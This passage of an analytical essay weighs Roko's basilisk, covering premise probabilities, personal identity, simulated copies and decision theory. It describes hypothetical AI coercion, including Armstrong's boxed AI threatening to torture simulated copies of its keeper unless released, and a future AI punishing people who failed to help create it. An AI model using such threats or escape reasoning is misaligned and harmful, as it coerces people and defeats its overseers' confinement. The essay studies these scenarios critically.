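A commenter under Yudkowsky's post used Kaufman's figures to show how hard proper conditioning is. The figures implied only about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to the point of revival. If everything did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become big and successful. That would make the technology for revival more likely, along with nearly everything else on the list, and nobody can easily adjust some 30 probabilities for an explanation they haven't thought of.

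A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two premises each have a probability of 10%. If they are independent, both are true 1% of the time. Now suppose both depend on the same underlying fact, a "root", which also has a probability of 10%. When the root is true, each premise holds 90% of the time, and when it is false, each holds about 1.1% of the time. Each premise still has a probability of about 10%:

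0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.011 ≈ 0.10

But the probability of both is now about 8%:

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.011 × 0.011 ≈ 0.08

With three such premises, the probability that all three are true is about 7%, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. If the root is true, each extra premise lowers the joint probability only slightly.

Logical decision theories are a root of this kind for the basilisk. P5 and P6 depend on them, and in the revised version P2 may as well. A critic who gives each of these premises 10% and multiplies gets 1 in 1,000. If all three depend on whether future AIs will use these theories, she should estimate how likely that is, and then how likely the premises are if they do. On the figures above, her result should be about 70 times higher. However, the three premises together can hardly be more probable than the root, so a good argument against the root counts against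 all three.

Some premises make others less likely. P5 and P8 are probably an example, because if one AI has a motive to punish people for what they did before it existed, a rival AI may have the same kind of motive. Suppose P5 has a probability of 10%. If P5 is true, P8 (no comparable agent would punish compliance) has a probability of 10%. If P5 is false, P8 has a probability of 95%, because rivals would then have little reason to punish anyone. The overall probability of P8 is therefore 86.5%. The probability that both premises are true is 10% × 10%, or 1%, but multiplying P5's 10% by P8's overall probability would wrongly give nearly 9%.

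People who ignore dependence can therefore underestimate the probability that P5 and P6 are both true, and overestimate the probability that P5 and P8 are both true.

### An illustrative estimate

The table below applies the chain rule to P1 to P8. The probabilities are made up to illustrate the method, and no one has measured any of them. P7 comes before P5 because the AI's motive depends on P7. The table omits P9 because that premise compares the harm with the burden of complying, which requires knowing the probability first.

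| Premise | Assumed probability, given the rows above | Reason for the figure | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, a powerful AI will exist | 80% | Many experts expect something close to it | 80% |
| P2, it wants to have been likelier or earlier | 30% | Many AIs might not care about their own past | 24% |
| P3, it can find out what she did | 50% | Good records survive for some people | 12% |
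| P4, the punishment falls on something she has reason to care about | 50% | She may be dead by then and indifferent to copies | 6% |
| P7, such threats move her | 30% | Most people ignore them | 1.8% |
| P5, it has a motive to punish after the fact | 5% | It must reason in an unusual way and be willing to torture | 0.09% |
| P6, her choice tracks what it would do | 30% | She can hardly tell a real threat from a bluff | 0.027% |
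| P8, no comparable agent punishes compliance | 10% | Rivals could have the same kind of motive | 0.0027% |

The result is about 1 in 37,000, but it is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising each figure after P1 by half, so that 30% becomes 45% and 10% becomes 15%, gives about 1 in 2,200. Lowering each of them by a third gives about 1 in 630,000. Neither change is very large for any single row, but the two results differ by a factor of almost 300. An estimate like this is more useful for finding which premise two people disagree about than for its final number.

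Roko once gave a figure about 74 times the illustrative estimate. Some months after his post, he returned to LessWrong and wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He said the potential for self-harm was large even after multiplying it by a small probability, and added that this probability was not very small: "More like 1/500 type numbers here". Eight premises would need to average about 46% each to produce that figure, which is close to treating every premise as a coin toss. He doesn't seem to have calculated it that way or shown any working. It was a passing remark by someone who was upset, and it may refer to the dangers of the whole set of ideas rather than to one AI's punishment.

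P1 has become much easier to believe since Roko wrote. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050.

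This raises the probability of the whole argument only in proportion to the increase in P1. A person who put P1 at 20% in 2010 and puts it at 80% now should multiply her estimate for the whole argument by four, from about 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 37,000 on the figures in the table. Certainty about P1 would raise it only to about 1 in 30,000. The probabilities of the remaining premises already assume that the AI exists, so news that it is coming doesn't change them. News about what kind of AI is coming could raise or lower them.

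The 80% is also only a rough guide to P1. An AI that does office work better than nearly everyone may be far from able to reconstruct a dead person's conduct or mind. On the other hand, P1 has no deadline, while the survey stopped at 2100. Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a survey in which the median date moved by more than 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labour instead of machines that can do most human jobs.

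### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

By making the table's figures a little more pessimistic and adding a few rows, a critic could bring the result down to one in a billion or less. She should not believe it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument for a tiny probability only gives the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the feared event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then:

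Pr(X) = Pr(X given A) × Pr(A) + Pr(X given not A) × Pr(not A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. She also gives the catastrophe a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, which is 1,000 times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, a mistake in the report would be a much better explanation than a one in a billion accident.

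One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic figure for serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The analysis used an argument of around 30 steps to estimate that the risk of the collider producing a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. Two researchers found a gap in the reasoning after the collider had been running for five years, though the risk was still very low after their correction.

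Physicists have given even smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The physics may well support that number, but no one can be that confident in the physics itself.

Reasoning about the basilisk is much less reliable than particle physics. If there is a 10% chance that the table leaves out something important, and the probability of punishment in that case is 1 in 1,000, the overall estimate rises from 1 in 37,000 to about 1 in 8,000. Had the table's estimate been 1 in a billion, the same correction would raise it to nearly the same figure, about 1 in 10,000. Once the table's estimate is low enough, further objections to individual premises hardly change the answer, because most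 of the remaining probability comes from the possibility that the whole approach is mistaken.

The same formula lowers very high estimates. A reader who gives each of the basilisk's eight premises a 99% probability would be 92% sure of the conclusion. If she also thinks there is an even chance that her reasoning contains a flaw she can't see, and that the conclusion is very unlikely if it does, she should be less than 50% sure.

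A critic gains more from a second, independent argument than from adding steps to the first, because, as Ord and colleagues note, it reduces the chance that everything rests on a mistake. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider took this approach to black holes. It argued that any black holes would decay, that any that did not decay would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, the survival of certain dense stars would still rule out a quick disaster. If a critic of the basilisk has three independent objections, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. This calculation doesn't apply to objections that share an assumption. Someone who rejects P5 and P6 because she accepts causal decision theory has only one objection, and if she is wrong about that theory, she loses her reason for rejecting both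 premises. Objections about personal identity and rival agents are less likely to fail for the same reason.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't make everything dangerous. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The basilisk does come with a proposed mechanism. But if the sceptic's reasoning fails in a way nobody has thought of, the resulting unknown AI could punish people for helping as easily as for refusing. The leftover probability is a reason to be cautious about saying that punishment is impossible, but it doesn't show which choice would avoid it.

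## Whether the punishment could reach the person threatened

The illustrative estimate gave even odds to P3, that the AI can find out what a particular person did, and to P4, that its punishment would fall on something she has reason to care about. Using one figure for everyone is misleading, because both premises depend on whether the person is still alive when the AI arrives. If she is, they are easy to satisfy. If she died long before, the AI would have to rebuild her from whatever she left behind. In the loosest versions of the basilisk, the AI simulates people of her general type instead of looking for her.

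### If she is still alive

The AI needs to know that she had heard of the argument and how little she gave. Payment records would show what she gave. It is harder to establish that she had heard of the argument if she never wrote about the subject, but the AI could question her, and a sufficiently advanced one might read the answer from her brain. This case needs no theory of personal identity, because the AI punishes the same person who held back.

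RationalWiki argues that the basilisk becomes meaningless for people who don't identify with simulations of themselves, since they would not feel the simulations' torture. That objection only helps people who die before the AI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AI to outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work by 2050, when someone who is 30 in 2026 will be 54. An AI with the power to punish anyone it chose might come much later, but young readers can't be sure they will have died by then.

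### If the AI has to rebuild her

Her brain would be the best source for reconstructing her. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes freezing a brain, analysing it layer by layer, recording its neurons and their connections, and loading the result into a computer model. A brain put into cold storage at death might be preserved well enough for this. Chalmers regards rebuilding a person from an old brain scan as much like ordinary uploading with a delay.

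Most people will leave behind only messages, photographs, purchase records and other people's memories of them. RationalWiki objects that the data for an accurate simulation would no longer exist, and that recovering it would mean reversing entropy. When a brain decays, its structure disperses into its surroundings, and the surviving records fit many different minds. An AI could build a mind that writes as the dead person did and holds the opinions they expressed, but it would have to invent whatever they never told anyone. Greater intelligence would not help it choose between minds that would have left exactly the same records.

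So for the dead, P3 is much easier to satisfy than P4. A bank statement may show that a woman held back, but it reveals almost nothing about what it was like to be her, so the AI might know whom to punish and still have no way to reach her.

Chalmers discusses reconstruction as something a person might hope for. He doubts that our successors will want to rebuild everyone who has left records, and he considers leaving them a bank account with compound interest to pay for the work. According to RationalWiki, some LessWrong users wanted to prevent their reconstruction and tried to work out how to erase the evidence an AI would need.

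If only living things can be conscious, as some theorists believe, no software copy could suffer. Chalmers disagrees. He imagines tiny machines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that work exactly the same way, so that the patient behaves normally throughout. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, then replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would have extinguished it. If it faded, she would lose much of her experience while sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that her consciousness would remain, and that a good enough simulation of a whole brain would be conscious too.

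If Chalmers is right that the brain's organisation is what matters for consciousness, a copy could probably suffer. An inaccurate copy might suffer as much as an accurate one, since it would still simulate a brain, only a slightly different one. But the less accurate the copy is, the weaker the case that its pain belongs to the person threatened.

### Whose pain it would be

Suppose the AI builds a perfect copy of a woman who died decades earlier. Whether she had reason to fear the copy's pain seems to depend on whether the copy is her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes the usual assumption that special concern for some future person is justified "only if he will be me".

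On biological views, a person lasts as long as a particular living organism does. A copy would be a different organism, so its pain would no more belong to the original person than an identical twin's would. Chalmers, who leans against this view, grants that having the same kind of mind is not enough to be the same person, because if someone killed him and spared a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, he would still be dead.

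According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century prefer some version of psychological continuity. On this view, you are the future being whose memories, beliefs and other mental features come from yours through the right sort of causal chain. Philosophers disagree about which sort is right. If a machine copied the entire mental contents of your brain into someone else's, Sydney Shoemaker would count the resulting person as you, but Peter Unger would not. A mind that an AI pieced together from old emails would have an even weaker claim to be you.

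The view also has trouble when there is more than one copy. If surgeons put each half of your brain into a different head, both recipients are psychologically continuous with you, but you cannot be two different people. The most common solution is to add the condition that a future being is you only if nobody else is continuous with you at the same time. An AI could then torture a dead woman only by making exactly one copy of her. If it made two or more, as in the versions of the basilisk with millions of copies, none of them would be her.

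Closest-continuer theories, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, have a similar oddity. While she is alive, that being is the living woman, so a simulation of her is someone else. After she dies, the same simulation might be her.

Hearing that the AI had made a second copy would be a strange reason to stop worrying. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Derek Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters. He imagines a Teletransporter that records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. Some people think he would wake up on Mars, and others think he would die. Parfit thinks they agree about everything that happens and disagree only about how to describe it.

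His argument uses a series of operations, each replacing more of a person's cells with exact duplicates. The patient survives if the surgeons replace none, but if they replace all of them, the result is the replica, which many people think is someone else. On their view, either there is a precise number of cells at which the patient stops being the same person, or in some of the cases between there is no fact about whether he survives. Parfit accepts the second. He thinks that in such cases "I shall feel that pain" and "I shan't" describe the same course of events, though it is natural to protest that only one of them can be true.

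Parfit thinks that psychological continuity and connectedness are mostly what matters. These come in degrees, and he thinks they matter less than people believe identity does. On his view, a woman has some reason to dread the torture of a faithful copy of herself, even if a second copy is made. She has less reason to dread the torture of a rough copy, because many of its memories and intentions would not come from her.

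A biological view of identity doesn't necessarily remove the fear either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, surgeons will move your brain into another man's head, and the resulting person will be in terrible pain unless one of you pays a large sum beforehand. On a biological view, he is the other man with a new brain. Yet you seem to have the stronger selfish reason to pay, since whoever wakes up in pain will remember your life. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, reports that Eric Olson and David Shoemaker both hold that a person's survival could be a biological matter while her self-concern follows psychological continuity. Gurba himself argues that any account of identity over time has ethical implications.

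RationalWiki attributes a much stronger view to Yudkowsky, that another instance of you is you and neither is the original. Jonah Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a person could survive uploading only if minds were abstract objects, which can have many instances, as a book can have many copies. The leading theories of identity treat a mind as a particular concrete thing, so he thinks they rule out surviving an upload, and that Chalmers's case for it fails. Chalmers himself is unsure and says he would hesitate before any upload that destroyed his brain. Given this disagreement, even odds on P4 are reasonable for a faithful copy but too generous for a reconstruction from ordinary records.

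An unselfish concern for the copy could also satisfy P4. Parfit insists that whether a creature is unconscious or in great pain is a real question, whatever one says about identity. If the copy suffers, somebody suffers, and a kind person has reason to care about that. But then the AI would not need a copy, because torturing any stranger would give a kind person the same reason to care.

### If the AI simulates people like her

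To simulate people of a general type, the AI would need a good understanding of human minds but no information about any particular person. None of the simulated people would be the person threatened. They would not be the same organism as her, and their memories and beliefs would not derive from hers, so they would also lack the relations that matter on Parfit's view. She may pity them, but she has no selfish reason to fear for them unless she might herself be one of the simulated people.

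That possibility is the basis of the variant mentioned earlier, in which you may already be inside the simulation. If you are, the AI can observe what you do, and the pain would be yours under any theory of identity, so P3 and P4 are both satisfied. The argument instead needs a reason to think that you are in a simulation.

### The AI in a box

Stuart Armstrong described a case of this kind in "The AI in a box boxes you", which he posted on LessWrong on 2 February 2010, almost six months before Roko's post. A boxed AI is one its keepers have confined so that all it can do is talk to them.

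In Armstrong's story, an AI has tried and failed to persuade its keeper, Dave, through a text terminal to let it out. It then threatens to create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he releases it. Dave may not care about copies, but the AI adds that it will start each one in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, replicate his experiences since then, and torture only those that refuse to release it. Then it asks, "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?"

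A text terminal gives the AI very little information from which to build a copy of Dave. This offers Dave only limited reassurance, because the AI could invent the missing memories and the copy could not check them against the real Dave's. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he can find no operational difference between a perfect predictor of your actions and a second copy of you. If there is none, an AI that predicted Dave perfectly might also have created a copy of him in the process.

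The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, had already worked out how confident someone in Dave's position should be. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from an organisation that he knows never misleads anyone. The organisation has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, with experiences indistinguishable from his, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should consider himself equally likely to be the duplicate or the original, and should therefore surrender.

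His proof uses a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. Researchers toss it while a man named Al is asleep, and duplicate him whatever the result. Let HA be the probability that the coin landed heads and the man who wakes is Al, TA the probability of tails and Al, and TD the probability of tails and the duplicate. If the man learns that he is Al, his probability for heads should stay at 10%. Elga thinks it should also stay at 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. He would have the same evidence if the researchers had used the coin to decide which of the two to wake, and merely waking up would tell him nothing about the toss. Therefore:

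HA / (HA + TA) = 10% and HA / (HA + TD) = 10%

These can both be true only if TA equals TD, so after tails he is as likely to be the duplicate as to be Al. Similar algebra gives the same result for heads.

Elga's second 10% is the controversial step. In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* (2005), Weatherson rejects the principle of equal credence. He argues that such principles usually confuse risk (roughly, knowing the odds) with uncertainty (having no idea what they are), and that they lead to incoherence in some paradoxical cases. In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021), Azhar, Guth and Namjoo accept the principle but consider Elga's justification circular. They agree that Dr. Evil ought to surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys being evil.

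Even if Elga is right, his principle applies only between people in the same possible world. He calls it "absurd" to extend it across possible worlds, because you would then have to think you were as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person. Dr. Evil knows that the duplicate exists, but Dave knows something similar only if he trusts the AI. Armstrong suggests considering a case in which the AI's design guarantees that Dave can trust it.

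Suppose Dave gives the AI's claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. If it is true, and he considers himself equally likely to be the original or any one of the three million copies, he is almost certainly a copy. His overall chance of being a copy is therefore just under 1 in 1,000, and even three billion copies would not raise it above 1 in 1,000.

Some people would instead give a hypothesis extra weight for every copy of Dave it contains. Three million copies would then raise the odds that he is a copy to about 3,000 to 1. A puzzle of Aaronson's shows how much the two methods differ. An experimenter tosses a fair coin while you are unconscious. If it lands tails, there is one of you, in a white room. If it lands heads, there are a thousand of you, one in a white room and 999 in blue ones. You wake up in a white room. If you started with even odds on the coin, you should now give heads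 about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because after heads you would almost certainly have seen blue walls. If you started by favouring heads a thousand to one because it contains a thousand times as many of you, you should now give even odds.

### The self-sampling argument

Readers of the basilisk have received no message, so they need some other evidence that they are in a simulation. The anthropic argument in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* uses only the fact that they are asking whether to create and punish simulated observers. It relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which is roughly that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Under the argument's first hypothesis, H0, the world is what it appears to be and contains about 7 billion people. Under H1, people who answered yes have filled the universe with observers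 asking the same question.

The evidence, D, is that you are asking it too. On the post's figures, D has a probability of 0.0001 under H0 and about 1 under H1, so Bayes' rule gives:

Pr(H1 given D) / Pr(H0 given D) = [Pr(H1) / Pr(H0)] × [1 / 0.0001]

The post calls the resulting factor of 10,000 "very clear evidence" for H1. If H0 and H1 are the only possibilities, its effect on different starting probabilities is:

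| Probability of H1 before considering D | Probability of H1 afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | about 1% |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 100 million |

H1 is true only if simulated minds are possible and conscious, and if people or AIs have both the resources to fill a universe with them and the will to punish those who answer no. With so many conditions, a very low starting probability is reasonable.

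The same calculation would work for any thought, and a rarer thought would give stronger supposed evidence. Suppose one person in ten million is now wondering whether penguins have knees. By the post's method, that person has evidence, at ten million to one, for a universe full of simulated people wondering the same thing.

A simplified case shows where the apparent evidence comes from. Suppose there are only 10,000 possible thoughts, and that in the ordinary world equal numbers of people are having each one. You think there is a 1% chance that somebody has filled the universe with observers who all have the same thought. If you have no reason to expect one thought more than another, each of the 10,000 possible filled universes has a probability of one in a million. You then notice that you are thinking about the basilisk. This multiplies the odds of the basilisk universe against the ordinary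 world by 10,000, which raises its probability from one in a million to 1%. It also rules out the other 9,999 filled universes, so the total probability that you are in a filled universe stays at 1%.

The evidence also cannot distinguish between universes full of people asking the same question. D is just as probable under H1 as it is if the simulators only want to study how people answer and never punish anyone, or if they punish the people who answer yes.

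The post answers the objection that the same argument would work for any thought by arguing that H1 at least explains why most observers would share yours. This is a fair reason not to treat all thoughts alike. Someone who feared punishment for answering no might have a motive to create people facing the same choice, while nobody has an obvious motive to fill a universe with people wondering about penguins. The basilisk universe may therefore deserve more than an equal share of the 1%. How much more depends on whether anyone would actually create these people and hurt the ones who refused.

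## Whether the AI would have a reason to carry out the threat

Suppose the AI exists, knows what a woman did decades earlier, and can make her or a faithful copy of her suffer. It still needs a reason to do so. Hurting her now can't change whether she helped or when the AI was built, and it would use energy and computing power that the AI could put toward its other goals. An AI that follows causal decision theory would therefore leave her alone. LessWrong users made this objection as soon as Roko posted.

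Punishing past acts often makes sense. A court that jails a thief cannot undo the theft, but it may discourage other thieves. The AI has no second creation to encourage, so punishing people would not benefit it in this way. It might want revenge for its own sake, which would require no special decision theory, but nothing in Roko's argument makes that desire likely. Unlike Roko's AI, which makes no announcement, human builders could make an ordinary threat. If a company announced today that its future AI would punish everyone who had not invested, the targets could still respond.

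### Alice and Bob, step by step

Punishing after the fact looks most reasonable in the case of Alice and Bob, the future program whose exact code she holds. In a made-up example, Alice loses 10 by leaving Bob the money and 50 if he punishes her. Bob gains 100 from the money and loses 1 by punishing her. Should his code have him punish her if he finds no money?

If Bob follows causal decision theory, he does nothing and Alice keeps her money, because punishing her would leave him with −1 instead of 0.

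If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he notices that Alice worked out his answer before she chose. Whatever his code outputs when there is no money, her calculation gave the same output. If the output is "do nothing", she kept her money and he gets 0. If it is "punish", she left the money because she preferred losing 10 to losing 50, and he gets 100 without having to punish anyone. So his code outputs "punish".

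If Bob runs and the money is not there, he may treat its absence as settled. He then has nothing to gain by carrying out the threat, which is the causal answer again. To follow through, he has to keep to the policy that was best before he looked. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* counts keeping to that policy as one of two separate ideas behind updateless decision theory. The other is that every instance of a procedure gives the same output, including instances in the past. A victim with only the first idea would still pay in the Retro Blackmail problem. A blackmailer has the same difficulty, because with only the first idea Bob would regard Alice's calculation as a past event that his policy cannot affect, so he needs both.

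Researchers study games like this one under the name "program equilibrium". In AXRP's episode *49* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld discusses these games, in which programs read each other's source code. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, such programs can cooperate in equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by switching programs. But *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out that full transparency generally allows many equilibria, some much worse for the players. Alice and Bob have at least two, since refusal without punishment is as stable as payment under threat. So even exact knowledge of the code does not guarantee that a threat will work.

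The case also assumes that Alice has Bob's exact code, that he knows how she responds to it, and that she is certain he will run. If she thought there was only a 10% chance that he would run, the expected punishment would be 5, less than the 10 she would have to pay, so she would keep her money. With these numbers, she pays only if the chance is above 20%.

The most important assumption is that her choice depends on what Bob would really do. Let *a* be the probability that she pays if he would punish her for refusing, and *b* the probability that she pays if he would not. Let V be what her payment is worth to him, and *c* the cost of punishing her. Following through is the better policy for Bob only if:

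(a − b) × V > (1 − a) × c

In the original case *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the left side is 100 and the right side is 0. If Alice would pay whether or not Bob is willing to punish her, because the idea frightens her, then *a* equals *b* and Bob gains nothing from being willing to punish her. P6 is the premise that *a* is greater than *b*.

### Why a bluff pays better

In 2014 Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument that this premise fails for human beings. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for readers distressed by such threats, reproduces it in full. He accepted that appealing to causal decision theory does not settle the question, since his own theory was one of several that challenge it. He objected that the AI would much prefer people to believe in the punishment without having to carry it out. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in which one player persuades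 the other that she will cooperate only if he does, then defects once he has cooperated. The other player would have to know a great deal about her to rule that out.

Suppose the AI threatens 100 people. As with Bob, the AI gains 100 from each person who complies and loses 1 for each person it punishes. If people believe it will carry out the punishment, 60 of them comply; otherwise, nobody does.

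| The AI's policy | People believe in the punishment | People do not believe in it |
|---|---|---|
| Punish everyone who refuses | 6,000 − 40 = 5,960 | 0 − 100 = −100 |
| Punish nobody | 6,000 | 0 |

In each column the AI does better by punishing nobody. That is enough for an AI that follows causal decision theory to decide against punishing, just as it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An AI that follows a logical decision theory also considers whether people's beliefs depend on its policy. If people could tell a real threat from a bluff, the only possible results would be 5,960 for punishing and 0 for bluffing, so the AI would punish. If they would believe the same thing in either case, the AI would have to compare the two figures within a column, and bluffing would be better under any of these theories.

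Someone who fears the basilisk learned about it from a post, an article or a friend, and would have encountered the same words and felt the same fear whether or not the AI that eventually appears punishes people. The AI could therefore see that a bluff would have had the same effect as a real threat. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* makes the same point: vaguely imagining a hypothetical AI does not count as simulating one. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone alive, including himself, knew enough to become a target even on purpose. He also mentioned other obstacles but would not describe them in case someone found a way around them, so nobody else can check whether they are good arguments.

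The long LessWrong thread on acausal threats objects that a detailed model of the AI might be unnecessary, because most of a superintelligence's mind has nothing to do with whether it tortures anyone. Perhaps the only part that matters is a short argument, which a human can follow as well as the AI can. If the argument is sound, both will reach the same conclusion.

This reply assumes what it needs to show, which is that the AI and the human reason identically. Two calculators agree because they are doing the same sum. But the AI can follow the human's argument as far as "people will expect punishment" and then consider whether actually punishing them adds anything. That depends on whether people can tell a real threat from a bluff. If they can't, the argument for punishing is unsound, and the AI has no reason to accept it merely because a frightened person did.

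### How rough a model could be enough

Yudkowsky's argument is much weaker if people can tell a bluff from a real threat even slightly. In the table, 60% of people comply with a real threat. If only 59% complied with a bluff, the AI would lose 100 by bluffing and save 40 by not carrying out the threat, so it should follow through. The break-even point is 59.6% compliance with a bluff.

Cooperation doesn't require perfect prediction either. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Cooperating then yields 1.8 on average, and defecting yields 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the choices match more than 75% of the time. The paper suggests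 that an AI could face programmers who predict it this well, but they would know its inner workings because they had built it.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* provides better support for the idea that a rough model may be enough. Its players learn only one number about each other, which measures how different their programs are. In one example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and her program cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1.

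If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. Suppose one of them lowers hers to 0.9. Her program now defects 20% of the time, which raises her average payoff by 0.2. But the gap between the thresholds also makes the other program defect 10% of the time, which lowers her average payoff by 0.3. She is better off leaving her threshold at 1, even though the error in the report is usually much larger than the gap.

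The paper also proves that one bit of information can be enough to support any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit her to. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents and finds that signals of similarity can lead them to cooperate. The agents saw only a score, not the record of behaviour it was based on.

A person might need very little information about the AI, as the thread's author says, but that information has to come from the AI's actual policy. In the proof, the single bit indicates with perfect reliability whether the other player has submitted exactly the required program. The paper shows that if the signal is the same whatever programs the players submit, only the equilibria of the ordinary game remain. Someone who imagines a future AI is in that position, because nothing in 2010 or 2026 produces a signal that depends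 on whether the AI will punish or bluff.

Even with a good signal, cooperation may not arise. In the paper's experiments, neural networks that started from random settings and learned to respond to each other generally ended up defecting. They reached partly cooperative equilibria only after the researchers trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves.

### What economists found about noisy commitments

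Economists have studied how well one party must see another's commitment for the commitment to have any effect. A firm that builds a large factory may scare off a rival, but only if the rival knows about the factory. Bob's policy has a similar role, because Alice responds to it before he acts.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates the advantage of moving first. If the second player is already sure what the first player will do, it dismisses any surprising report as an error, so the first player gains nothing by committing. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, reached a similar result for many standard games in which the second player must pay a small cost to look. The payoffs are the same as if looking were impossible.

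These results would count against the basilisk if they held generally, but Bagwell's depends on players not randomising. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that if players may randomise, his game always has an equilibrium in which the first player keeps nearly all of the advantage, as long as the noise is small. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on similar games in which experienced players' behaviour did not support his prediction.

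A little noise may therefore weaken a commitment only slightly, but the person who fears the basilisk sees nothing of the AI's policy at all. Morgan and Vardy's result fits her situation better, because understanding a superintelligence well enough to tell whether it is bluffing would take enormous effort, if a human could do it at all. Success would only make her a better target. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would make that effort.

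### When the weaker party does the predicting

In Newcomb's problem the predictor is usually the more capable party, but in the basilisk a human has to predict a machine that can reconstruct everything she thought. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proves the outcomes of two versions of Newcomb's problem in which both sides search for mathematical proofs about each other.

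In one version, the predictor can search through proofs of any length, while the agent can search only up to a limit. But the agent has stronger axioms, which let it prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. The agent takes one box and finds the million. The other version swaps their abilities. The agent can then work out directly what the predictor did, so it treats the contents of the box as fixed and takes both boxes. The predictor proves in advance that the agent will do this, so it leaves the box empty.

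The second version is closer to the basilisk. An AI that can work out exactly what a woman expected of it may treat her expectation as a settled fact too, and then it has no reason to punish her. To reason as in the first version, it would need grounds for trusting her prediction, and her guess gives it none. The comparison is imperfect because the predictor in the second version is still good enough to prove what the agent will do. The post also describes that outcome as a problem, because extra computing power leaves the agent worse off. A better decision theory might give a different answer.

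Rough knowledge of a stronger mind can nevertheless be useful. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and a very capable AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither receives anything. The human has only heard that the AI is a powerful predictor. He expects it to foresee his choice, so he writes 9, and the AI writes 1. The human's rough model of the AI benefits him rather than the AI, so the game is a poor precedent for an AI that hopes to exploit a human.

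### Odds of one in 10²⁴

The inequality for Bob shows that the objection that punishment would waste resources is weaker than it first appears. If the AI stands to gain a whole universe and punishing one person takes almost no resources, even a tiny difference between *a* and *b* would give it a reason to carry out the threat.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread recalled an earlier argument in which someone asked whether the AI could really push the probability that punishment was worthwhile below something like 1 in 10²⁴. Nate Soares, co-author of the functional decision theory paper, had answered that it could.

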